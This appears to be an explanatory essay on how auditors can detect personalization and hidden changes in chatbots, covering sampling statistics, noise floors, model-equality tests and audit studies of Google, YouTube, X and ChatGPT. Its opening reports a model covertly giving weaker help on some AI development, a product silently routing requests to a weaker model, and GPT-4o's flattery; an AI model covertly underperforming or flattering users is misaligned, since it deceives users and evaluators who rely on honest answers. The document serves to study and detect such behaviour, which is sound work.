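One case became public only because the company disclosed it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated in the model's 319-page system card, a document about safety and testing, that the model would covertly give weaker help with some advanced AI development. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers who read the passage protested within hours, and about a day after the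 release Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible.

Users had little time to find the restriction by comparing answers, so the case doesn't prove that they would have failed. But the fault was rare and looked like an ordinary mediocre answer, which would have made it hard to spot. Even Fable 5's other restrictions caused trouble for professional testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code could pass a flagged request to a weaker model and record the switch only in a separate log, so testers had to search that log to learn which model had answered.

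Automated measurements suggest that many changes go unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, requesting one token each time and checking whether its probability had shifted. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Most of these changes may be harmless, since a shift in a token's probability doesn't necessarily make answers worse. But counting only the changes users complained about would miss many of them.

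The faults users have missed are unlikely to resemble the ones they found. Users found GPT-4o's flattery because it reached nearly everyone at once. A chatbot that slowly learned to take Maya's side would affect only her account, and she would like it. None of the faults users found in these cases depended mainly on what a product had stored about a particular person. Such faults may be rare, or users may be unable to find them by comparing answers. Either explanation would be consistent with the known cases.

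## How many comparisons it takes to see a pattern

Whether people can find a fault that affects only some accounts depends on how many answers they compare and which accounts those answers come from. If they assume how common the fault is, they can use elementary statistics to calculate the number of comparisons needed.

### Separating users from runs

Score an answer about the deposit as 1 if it tells the friend who cancelled to pay, and 0 if it doesn't. The score for user *i* on run *j* is then

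Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the average over all users and runs. The user effect, u<sub>i</sub>, is a user's long-run average minus μ, and the run effect, e<sub>ij</sub>, is what chance adds on a particular run. Suppose half of all accounts are like Maya's, which gets "pay" 75 percent of the time, and half are like Jonas's, which gets it 30 percent of the time. Then μ is 0.525 and the user effects are +0.225 and −0.225. When Maya gets "pay", her score of 1 is the sum of 0.525, 0.225 and a run effect of 0.25.

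Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits the same way. The user variance is 0.225², or 0.0506. A yes-or-no answer with probability *p* has a run variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.1875 for Maya and 0.21 for Jonas, or 0.1988 on average. The total variance is 0.2494.

An auditor who collects one answer per user, as in the study of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, can estimate only the total variance. If every account had the same 52.5 percent chance of answering "pay", the total would also be 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.2494.

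Two answers per user are enough to separate the two variances. When the auditor subtracts one answer from the other, μ and the user effect cancel, and only the difference between the two run effects remains. The average square of that difference is twice the run variance, so half of it estimates the run variance. In the example, the two answers disagree for 39.75 percent of accounts. Each disagreement has a squared difference of 1, so the estimated run variance is 0.1988. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves a user variance of 0.0506. If all accounts were alike, the two answers would disagree for 49.9 percent of them, and the user variance would be zero. An auditor would need about 190 accounts, with two answers each, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the user effect at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

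Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same split for benchmarks, with questions in the place of users. An average over *n* users with K answers each has a variance of

(user variance + run variance / K) / n

Repeating the question reduces only the run variance. With 100 accounts and ten answers each, the variance is (0.0506 + 0.0199)/100, which gives a standard error, or typical chance error, of 2.7 percentage points. An auditor who treated the 1,000 answers as coming from 1,000 independent users would report a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small. The 1,000 answers estimate the average only about as precisely as 350 answers from separate users would.

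This mistake can be large. Miller found that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. According to the software paper *evalci* (2026), random sampling can make a model's scores on two runs differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Setting the temperature to zero would not solve the problem, and Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. If the verdict depended on a single token, Maya would always get "pay" and Jonas never would, so the 45-point gap between them would look like 100 points.

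### Rare behavior

If a fault appears with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A fault that appears once in 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of showing up in 1,000 tries and a 95 percent chance in about 3,000.

The same arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. If *n* tries produce no case, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a clean record would occur only about 5 percent of the time. 300 answers without a fault suggest a rate below 1 percent. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples, giving 15 percent for 20 tries when the exact figure is 13.9. The airline assistant recommended a refund in all 20 runs without a sales goal, but its long-run rate of recommending the voucher could still be one in eight.

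Whether the tries come from one account or many also matters. If every account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing the fault on each answer, one user who asks 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But if one account in 1,000 always shows the fault and the rest never do, that user has a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing it, however often they ask. A 95 percent chance of finding it then requires testing about 3,000 different accounts.

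*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single try can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each at a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more beyond 1,000 samples per request.

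An AI model judged these answers. If it wrongly flagged even one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false flag. It must have made this mistake less often on Olmo's answers, since only 17.9 percent of requests got any flag, but some of the counts may still be too high.

### When the fault affects only a few users

Suppose a chatbot refuses 5 percent of ordinary requests. After an update, it refuses 55 percent of requests from the 2 percent of users whose stored memories mention a legal dispute, and still refuses 5 percent from everyone else. The refusal rate across all users is then 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 55, or 6 percent, so a severe fault for a few people raises the average by only one point.

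An auditor who doesn't know which users are affected might compare answers from before and after the update. Miller gives a general formula for the sample size. When each answer comes from a different user, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80 percent. For rates of 5 and 6 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1039/0.0001, or about 8,150 answers in each group.

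If the auditor knows which users are affected, the comparison is between refusal rates of 5 and 55 percent, and the formula gives about ten answers per group. The formula's approximation is poor for such small samples, because ten unaffected users would produce only half a refusal on average. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation, has only about a 53 percent chance of detecting the difference with ten answers per group. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes 14 answers per group, still far fewer than 8,150.

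The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the affected share:

| Share of users affected | Refusal rate across all users | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | About 10 |
| 10% | 10% | About 430 |
| 2% | 6% | About 8,150 |
| 1% | 5.5% | About 31,200 |
| 0.2% | 5.1% | About 750,000 |

Halving the share of users affected halves the difference in the averages, which roughly quadruples the number of answers needed because the formula divides by the square of that difference. Detecting a fault that affects one user in 500 would take about 1.5 million answers across the two groups, even though the affected users get refusals more than half the time.

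Repeated answers help auditors identify affected users, as well as separate personalization from chance. If everyone asks twice, 0.25 percent of unaffected users and about 30 percent of affected users are refused both times. Affected users are only 2 percent of the population but 71 percent of the people refused twice. An auditor could then look for what those people have in common.

### Patterns that chance produces

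Careful testers may collect too few answers to find a real fault, but the public collects enough to find patterns that arise by chance. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to a figure cited by Wang and colleagues. Suppose that in one million pairs of friends, a small fraction of those users, both friends ask it about the same five quarrels, and that each answer is equally likely to back either friend, regardless of who asks. For each quarrel, the chance that it tells both friends they are right is one in four. It will do so in all five quarrels for about 980 of the pairs.

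Each of those pairs would seem to have excellent evidence of tailored sycophancy, and they are the pairs most likely to post about it. Chance can produce similar evidence for almost any suspicion, such as that the chatbot is colder to women or refuses more often at night. Testing the suspicion on new answers guards against this, because a pair whose streak was luck has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of repeating it with five new quarrels.

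Researchers have the same problem when they search through many subgroups. Suppose an auditor tests 29 groups of users for unusually frequent refusals, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each test. If no group is affected and the tests are independent, there is a 77 percent chance that at least one test will still raise a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which allows each test a 0.17 percent risk. This keeps the risk of any false alarm across the 29 tests at or below 5 percent, even if the groups overlap.

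By the formula above, correcting for 29 tests roughly doubles the number of answers needed for 80 percent power. In the refusal example, 20 answers from each of 29 groups would almost certainly expose the affected group if the auditor compared each group with all the others. That is 580 answers in total, far fewer than the 16,300 needed to compare averages before and after the update. But this works only if one of the groups closely matches the affected users. If the auditor divides people by age and sex and the fault depends on a stored note about a lawsuit, every group will contain a few affected users and the fault will be diluted again.

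Researchers who make many comparisons and can tolerate a few errors can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag. Wang and colleagues used it when they compared the API with the chat interface across 63 combinations of system and benchmark. Without a correction, 63 tests would produce about three false alarms on average even if the API and the chat interface never differed.

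Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, studied how to find a harmed group from complaints alone. They tested their method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. For each of 29 groups defined by age and sex, they checked whether the group's share of the reports was more than twice its share of vaccinated people. They applied a Bonferroni correction and set thresholds that accounted for checking the data after every new report, since each check adds another chance of a false alarm. One version of the test correctly identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports.

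The method needs an assumption about how readily different groups report harm. If a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report the harm, it suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. When two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the method finds the larger one first. Complaints could reveal outright refusals this way, but they would be much less useful for detecting tailored sycophancy, which tends to please the people it affects.

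### Comparing whole sets of answers

Counting refusals works only if the auditor already suspects refusals. A two-sample distribution test is broader because it checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced such a test for language models, to check whether companies offering access to an open model are running the version its developer published.

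Their best version of the test compares two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. Suppose two answers from Maya's account match at 20 positions on average, two from Jonas's account also match at 20, and an answer from Maya's account matches one from Jonas's at 14. The test adds the two within-account averages and subtracts twice the between-account average, which gives 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If both accounts drew from the same distribution, the result would be close to zero.

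The auditor can test whether a result of 12 could be due to chance by pooling the answers, then repeatedly relabeling them at random as Maya's or Jonas's and recomputing the result. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1.2 percent, below the usual 5 percent threshold.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered by storing their numbers less precisely or adding a hidden statistical watermark to their output. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the change. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published models. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

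The test is weaker when only some answers come from a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from an original model with answers from a compressed copy. When the copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test raised an alarm about 5 percent of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20 percent of the time even when every answer came from the copy. They also warn that harmless differences in the software that runs a model can trigger the test. A positive result shows that two sources differ, but the auditor still has to find out whether the difference harms anyone.

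Later methods need fewer answers from the service being tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires only one per prompt. The auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model, typically generating 100 answers per prompt, then scores all the answers using the copy's probabilities and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. With 200 prompts, about 20 of the service's answers should fall in the lowest tenth, and 40 would be strong evidence of a different model. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognize the audit and switch to the right model. But the method needs a full copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *DiFR* (2025) points out that also fixing the random numbers used in sampling would leave far fewer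 answers that a substitute model could pass off as genuine.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the first token of each answer. The method uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied at a temperature of zero, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make one token win every time. If both tokens are equally likely, three requests still return the same token 25 percent of the time by chance, so the method uses several prompts. With five prompts, this would happen on all of them by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

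This method matched the accuracy of the best earlier text-only test at about a thirtieth of the cost. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at eight of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed that the provider had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The method suits a single service that many people share, because it can show when the model changed, but not whether Maya and Jonas get different advice.

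### Estimating rare behavior from fewer samples

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving in any one answer, 500 ordinary samples have a 95 percent chance of containing no misbehavior. Angell and colleagues can estimate a probability this low from 500 samples with a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make the misbehavior common, then correct for the change. Suppose the altered model misbehaves in half its answers, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

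The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy, which Angell and colleagues tested in two small models with 20 leading questions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and draws more samples from partly written answers that seem to be heading toward the fault. Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, so a provider could use them on its own products but ordinary users could not.

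An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28 percent for one rewording. Two users who type what they believe is the same question in their own words may therefore face very different risks.

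*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts behavior across many different prompts. If prompt *i* causes the fault with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p<sub>i</sub>). This chance can be high even when every prompt looks safe. For example, it is 86 percent for 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the fault.

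Their forecasts rely on a regularity among the riskiest prompts. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest failure probability tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. With 10,000 prompts, it should shrink to about 2.67, which is a probability of about 1 in 460. With 100,000, it should shrink to about 1.78, or about 1 in 60. Developers could thus use a test of 1,000 prompts that produced no failures to predict that some prompt will fail regularly after release.

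The researchers used Claude models from 2024 and prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to predict a problem, but not how many users it will affect. The forecasts use only the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so they depend on which prompts were included. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling full answers took too much computation.

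The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which trains models to make such forecasts more accurate, warns that the forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. A user's stored memories are part of the input. If the test prompts contain no memories, the forecast could be far too low for users whose memories trigger the fault.

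## Audit designs that separate personalization from chance

Long before chatbots were common, researchers had to separate personalization from chance in search engines and in recommender systems, the programs that pick videos or posts for each user. They adapted a method from research on discrimination. In a typical hiring study, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, randomly choosing which employer gets which name. If résumés with one name get fewer replies across many employers, the name is the likely cause.

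### Five kinds of audit

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They argued that people who try out a personalized system on their own are unlikely to learn how it treats everyone else, so finding a pattern takes a systematic study. They described five designs:

| Audit | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
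| Code audit | Read the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and complex code rarely shows how it will treat real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Survey users or collect records of their normal use | The researchers vary nothing, so they can't easily identify causes |
| Scraping audit | Send automated requests to the platform | The requests may not resemble those of ordinary users |
| Sock puppet audit | Create artificial users with known traits | It feeds false data to the platform and may break its terms |
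| Crowdsourced audit | Pay or ask real people to carry out set tasks | Recruiting enough people is expensive |

A code audit would reveal little about a chatbot. Sandvig and colleagues point out that a published algorithm won't contain an explicit instruction to discriminate, and that expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one published part of Reddit's ranking code did. A language model is even harder to read because its behavior depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

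Chatbot researchers have used the other four designs. The studies of donated ChatGPT memories were noninvasive user audits, the repeated tests of refusals on Wikipedia pages were scraping audits, and the study of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini accounts was a crowdsourced audit. Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising, partly because paying people to use a website seemed less legally risky than using automated accounts. But auditors can't measure chance variation with any of these designs unless they also repeat the test without changing anything.

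### The noise floor

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, worked out how to separate personalization from chance in Google Search results in fall 2012. Two people could get different results for the same search even if Google had no information about them. Google was constantly updating its index of the web, its data centers sometimes returned different results, and it could be running A/B tests. One search could also affect the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing store "urban outfitters" got results about stores in Hawaii as well as Boston.

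The researchers removed as many of these differences as they could. Their test accounts sent each search at the same moment, to the same Google address and usually from neighboring internet addresses. They waited 11 minutes between searches, because the effect of an earlier search disappeared after about ten. To measure the variation that remained, they ran one account in duplicate. The two copies had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. This difference is the noise floor, and only differences above it count as personalization:

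personalization = (difference between a user and a control) − (difference between two controls)

Suppose two control accounts differ on 5 results in 100, and a user's results differ from a control's on 17. Personalization then accounts for about 12 of the user's differences, and the other 5 would probably have occurred without it.

Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and had each of them run 80 searches through a relay server. For each search, two nearly unused accounts sent the same search to Google. On average, 11.7 percent of results differed because of personalization. The true figure was probably higher, because the relay worked only with a version of Google Search that had some personalization switched off. Searches for companies and political subjects, such as "gap" and "greece", varied the most between users, while factual and medical searches such as "what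 is gout" varied the least. Much of the personalization involved location, with users seeing different local branches of a store.

To find the causes, the researchers created sock puppet accounts, one for each value of a trait plus a duplicate of one of them. To test gender, for example, they used a male account, two female accounts and an account marked "other". Each account ran 120 searches a day for a week. Only location and being logged in had an effect above the noise floor. Age, gender, choice of browser, and past searches, clicks and browsing did not.

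They compared the results in two ways. The Jaccard index is the number of results two lists share divided by the number of distinct results across both. If one list has ten results and the other has the same ten plus one more, the index is 10/11, or 0.91. The average for accounts in different states was also 0.91. The edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other, so it also reflects differences in order. It averaged 2.12 across states.

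An accident during the study shows how easily an auditor could mistake noise for personalization. The researchers rented 22 servers in Virginia, and nine of them got British search results no matter which account they used, probably because Google had misjudged their location. If an auditor had run the female accounts on those nine servers and the male accounts on the other 13, Google would have seemed to treat women differently.

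Surprisingly, search history showed no effect. Hannak and colleagues suggest that past searches may affect results only for a few minutes. Or the sock puppets' histories may have been too short or too artificial to trigger the personalization that a real user would get after years of searching.

### Simulated and real viewers on YouTube

This problem is greater for recommender systems, which respond to what people watch. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that imitated users with different political tastes. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded the suggestions on its YouTube homepage, picked a starting video and followed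 the "up next" suggestions through 20 more.

The training worked, in that the first homepage suggestion was very left for 58 percent of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5 percent of the very-right ones. Following the suggestions barely made the videos more extreme, with the average for very-right puppets moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. But the share of suggestions from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth. About 36 percent of the puppets came across at least one such suggestion.

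That last figure doesn't show that YouTube singled out a third of the puppets, because chance could produce it. If every puppet had a 2 percent chance of such a suggestion at each of 20 steps, 33 percent would get at least one. The difference between categories is better evidence of personalization. The figure was 40 percent for very-right puppets and 32 percent for left and center ones, a gap too large to be chance with so many puppets.

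In data donation, real people give researchers records of what a system showed them, so the researchers don't need to invent users. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022), 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. The extension also saved a copy of the page for each YouTube video they watched, so the researchers could see the suggestions people ignored as well as the ones they followed.

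Among people who did not already subscribe to alternative or extremist channels, only 3 percent watched a video from one because YouTube had recommended it. A small group of people with high levels of racial or gender resentment made up most of the audience for these channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. The researchers concluded that YouTube's recommendations were not leading people to increasingly extreme videos at that time, though they described their figures as a lower bound.

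The two studies thus give different impressions of the same platform. Their figures are not directly comparable, because one counts puppets that got a suggestion and the other counts people who acted on one, and they use different lists of channels. The most important difference is that the puppets always watched the next suggested video, whereas people choose what to watch. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

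Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, showed that both findings could be true. They simulated 600 users and a simple recommender with 600 items on five political topics. When users who started with a far-right item picked suggestions at random, the share of far-right suggestions grew from about 13 percent to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users of the same recommender picked what they liked, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have from the whole catalog without a recommender. The model is much simpler than YouTube, so it shows that the findings are compatible, but not that they differ because of how users choose.

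Donated records also have a weakness, because a real user has no duplicate account to compare with. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analyzed the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalized if it was related to something the user had done before, such as liking a recent video with the same hashtag. A common hashtag could easily match by coincidence. To check their method, they compared the real histories with random ones and collected recommendations for five automated accounts with fixed habits, including one that skipped every video. They estimated that TikTok had personalized 30 to 50 percent of the first thousand videos each user saw.

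### Giving sock puppets a real person's history

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, a study of donated TikTok histories, argues that sock puppets, automated accounts that simulate users, lack the authenticity and diversity of real users. Later work partly supports this criticism. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes about nine person-months spent trying to repeat earlier sock puppet studies. Small changes to the simulated users, such as slightly different interests or more frequent actions, could change the findings. TikTok's own records also suggested that its recommender may have ignored some of the puppets' actions.

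One audit design uses automated accounts to copy a real person's behavior. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 120 videos that real Americans had watched. For each of 125 people, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in the original order. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, another picked at random from those suggestions, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

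All four accounts had the same history when they separated, so any later difference in what they watched came either from who was choosing the videos or from chance. Two accounts that watch exactly the same videos still get different recommendations, so the researchers planned three runs for each person and completed an average of 2.61.

On average, the accounts that let YouTube choose watched less partisan videos than the ones that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. This is compatible with the growth in problematic suggestions that Haroon and colleagues found, because they compared later suggestions with earlier ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's choices with the viewer's own.

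The method still needs access to real viewing histories, and a history of 120 videos may not capture years of use. Starting with new accounts is a common limitation. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, warns that new accounts may not show how the platform treats long-time users. Its simulated teenagers also had one interest each, while real teenagers have several.

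### AI agents as sock puppets

Auditors have started to use language models to control their sock puppets, because a model can make a plausible guess about whether a conservative retiree would like a particular joke, which a script can't do. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), for instance, uses a model to label each video's topic and stance to help predict how the simulated user would react.

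*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on the social network X. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election began. GPT-4o controlled each account, following a written description of one of 14 invented people whose traits came from census and survey data. The model read every post in the feed and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

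Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts, in four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the others, the researchers changed one thing that X could see or infer, which was the user's age, gender or location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so X might see a 55-year-old whose account behaved exactly like that of a 25-year-old. The researchers wanted to measure

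Δ = E[Y | s<sub>1</sub>, π] − E[Y | s<sub>0</sub>, π]

Here π is the persona's fixed way of behaving, and s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> are two versions of the profile, such as age 25 and age 55. Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is its average over the feeds that accounts of that type might get. Δ is hard to measure in real people, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also behave differently. The 20 accounts in each group show how much feeds vary when neither the profile nor the persona changes, so they serve the same purpose as Hannak and colleagues' duplicate account.

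The profile changes had almost no effect when averaged over all 14 personas. The researchers tested three changes on six kinds of content, such as political or toxic posts. Two of these 18 average effects were significant at the usual 5 percent level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that level before correction, about twice the 13 expected by chance. A combined test for each kind of content also found more variation than chance could explain. The same change raised the share of left-leaning posts for some personas and lowered it for others, so these effects canceled out in the average.

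Twenty accounts per group are too few to show reliably which personas X treated differently, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. But it points to a risk in auditing a chatbot by averaging over all its users. If a chatbot were harsher to Maya after learning her age and gentler to Jonas after learning his, the average could show no effect of age.

The study also compared X's "For You" feed, which an algorithm selects, with a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows. Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the chronological feed and about 5.4 percent of the algorithmic one, a 39 percent increase. Left-leaning personas accounted for this increase. The toxic share of their feeds rose by 80 percent, while the share for right-leaning personas did not change significantly.

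GPT-4o may react to posts differently from the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that an audit can still work if GPT-4o behaves the same way across the accounts being compared and realistically enough to trigger personalization. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, for example, it does so whether the age in the profile is 25 or 55, so the error cancels when the researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

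This is a good defense of the comparisons between profiles if the error affects both groups equally. It is a weaker defense of the figures for toxic posts, because the posts GPT-4o liked helped determine which posts X showed next. Real users with the same politics might like different posts and get a different feed.

### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterm elections

A Princeton University team took repeated measurements on real ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the US midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy on November 18, reports the first results. The analysis is preliminary, and the center says the numbers may change.

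Between October 31 and November 3, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first answered questions about their party, ideology and how they planned to vote. The researchers did not pass these answers to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of them from earlier chats.

Participants then installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the effects of tariffs, local election news, and where the Senate candidates stood on issues such as corporate corruption. Some were requests for advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate someone should choose if their main concern was the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Participants could read the answers and hide any part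 before sharing them.

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side). The judges were not told which answers came from accounts with memory on.

The difference between the two memory-off answers provides the noise floor. Suppose an Ohio Democrat's memory-off answers to one question are rated 0 and +1, a difference of 1 point. If both memory-on answers are rated −1, they differ from the memory-off answers by 1 and 2 points, or 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 points above the noise floor. One question can't show that memory changed the answers, but if memory had no effect, this excess would average about zero over many questions and participants.

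Answers with memory on differed from answers with memory off more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. The excess was 0.12 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. Chance alone would produce an excess this large in fewer than one in 1,000 such studies.

With memory on, answers also moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that the excess appeared simply because memory made answers more erratic, since extra randomness would not follow party lines. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the first result, with a p-value below 5 percent rather than below 0.1 percent.

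Both effects are very small. The excess of 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial difference in ChatGPT's tone or sources, and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

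No participant could have noticed a shift of this size, because each person had only two answers to a question under each setting, and those two differed by chance. If one person's answers to a question varied from run to run by a full standard deviation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 would require about 1,570 answers with memory on and as many with it off. If the answers varied only half as much, it would still require about 390 of each. Users also rarely see what ChatGPT would have told them without memory, and an answer that leans slightly toward their own views may seem balanced to them.

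Comparing answers with friends would not have helped reveal the shift, because two answers from a single account could differ just as much. An audit that averaged everyone's answers could also miss it, because the shift went in opposite directions for the two parties.

The study has some weaknesses that more participants would not fix. ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location with memory off, so the results measure only the effect of memory, and the total effect of personalization could be larger. The judges may also have guessed which answers had used memory, for instance if an answer mentioned the user's job. The study also doesn't identify the memories that caused the shift. A farmer might reasonably want ChatGPT to tell him more about crop tariffs because of his work, even if the answer ended up more favorable to one party.

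### What carries over to chatbots

The basic method of the Google study also works for chatbots. Auditors can send the same question at the same moment, repeat it under each setting, change one thing at a time and count only differences above the noise floor. They also have to choose whether to repeat questions within one account or across duplicate accounts. The Princeton team compared each account with itself, so a hidden trial of a new model on some accounts would affect answers with memory on and off alike, and would be unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of memory. To find such trials, auditors would need duplicate accounts, which Hannak and colleagues used.

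Keeping one test from affecting the next is harder with a chatbot that has memory than it was on Google in 2012, when an 11-minute wait was enough. The chatbot can draw on an earlier conversation months later, so the second answer to a question may depend on the first. Even a deleted conversation can affect answers for a while. Auditors can use unsaved chats, where the product offers them, or randomize the order of the settings so that neither always comes first.

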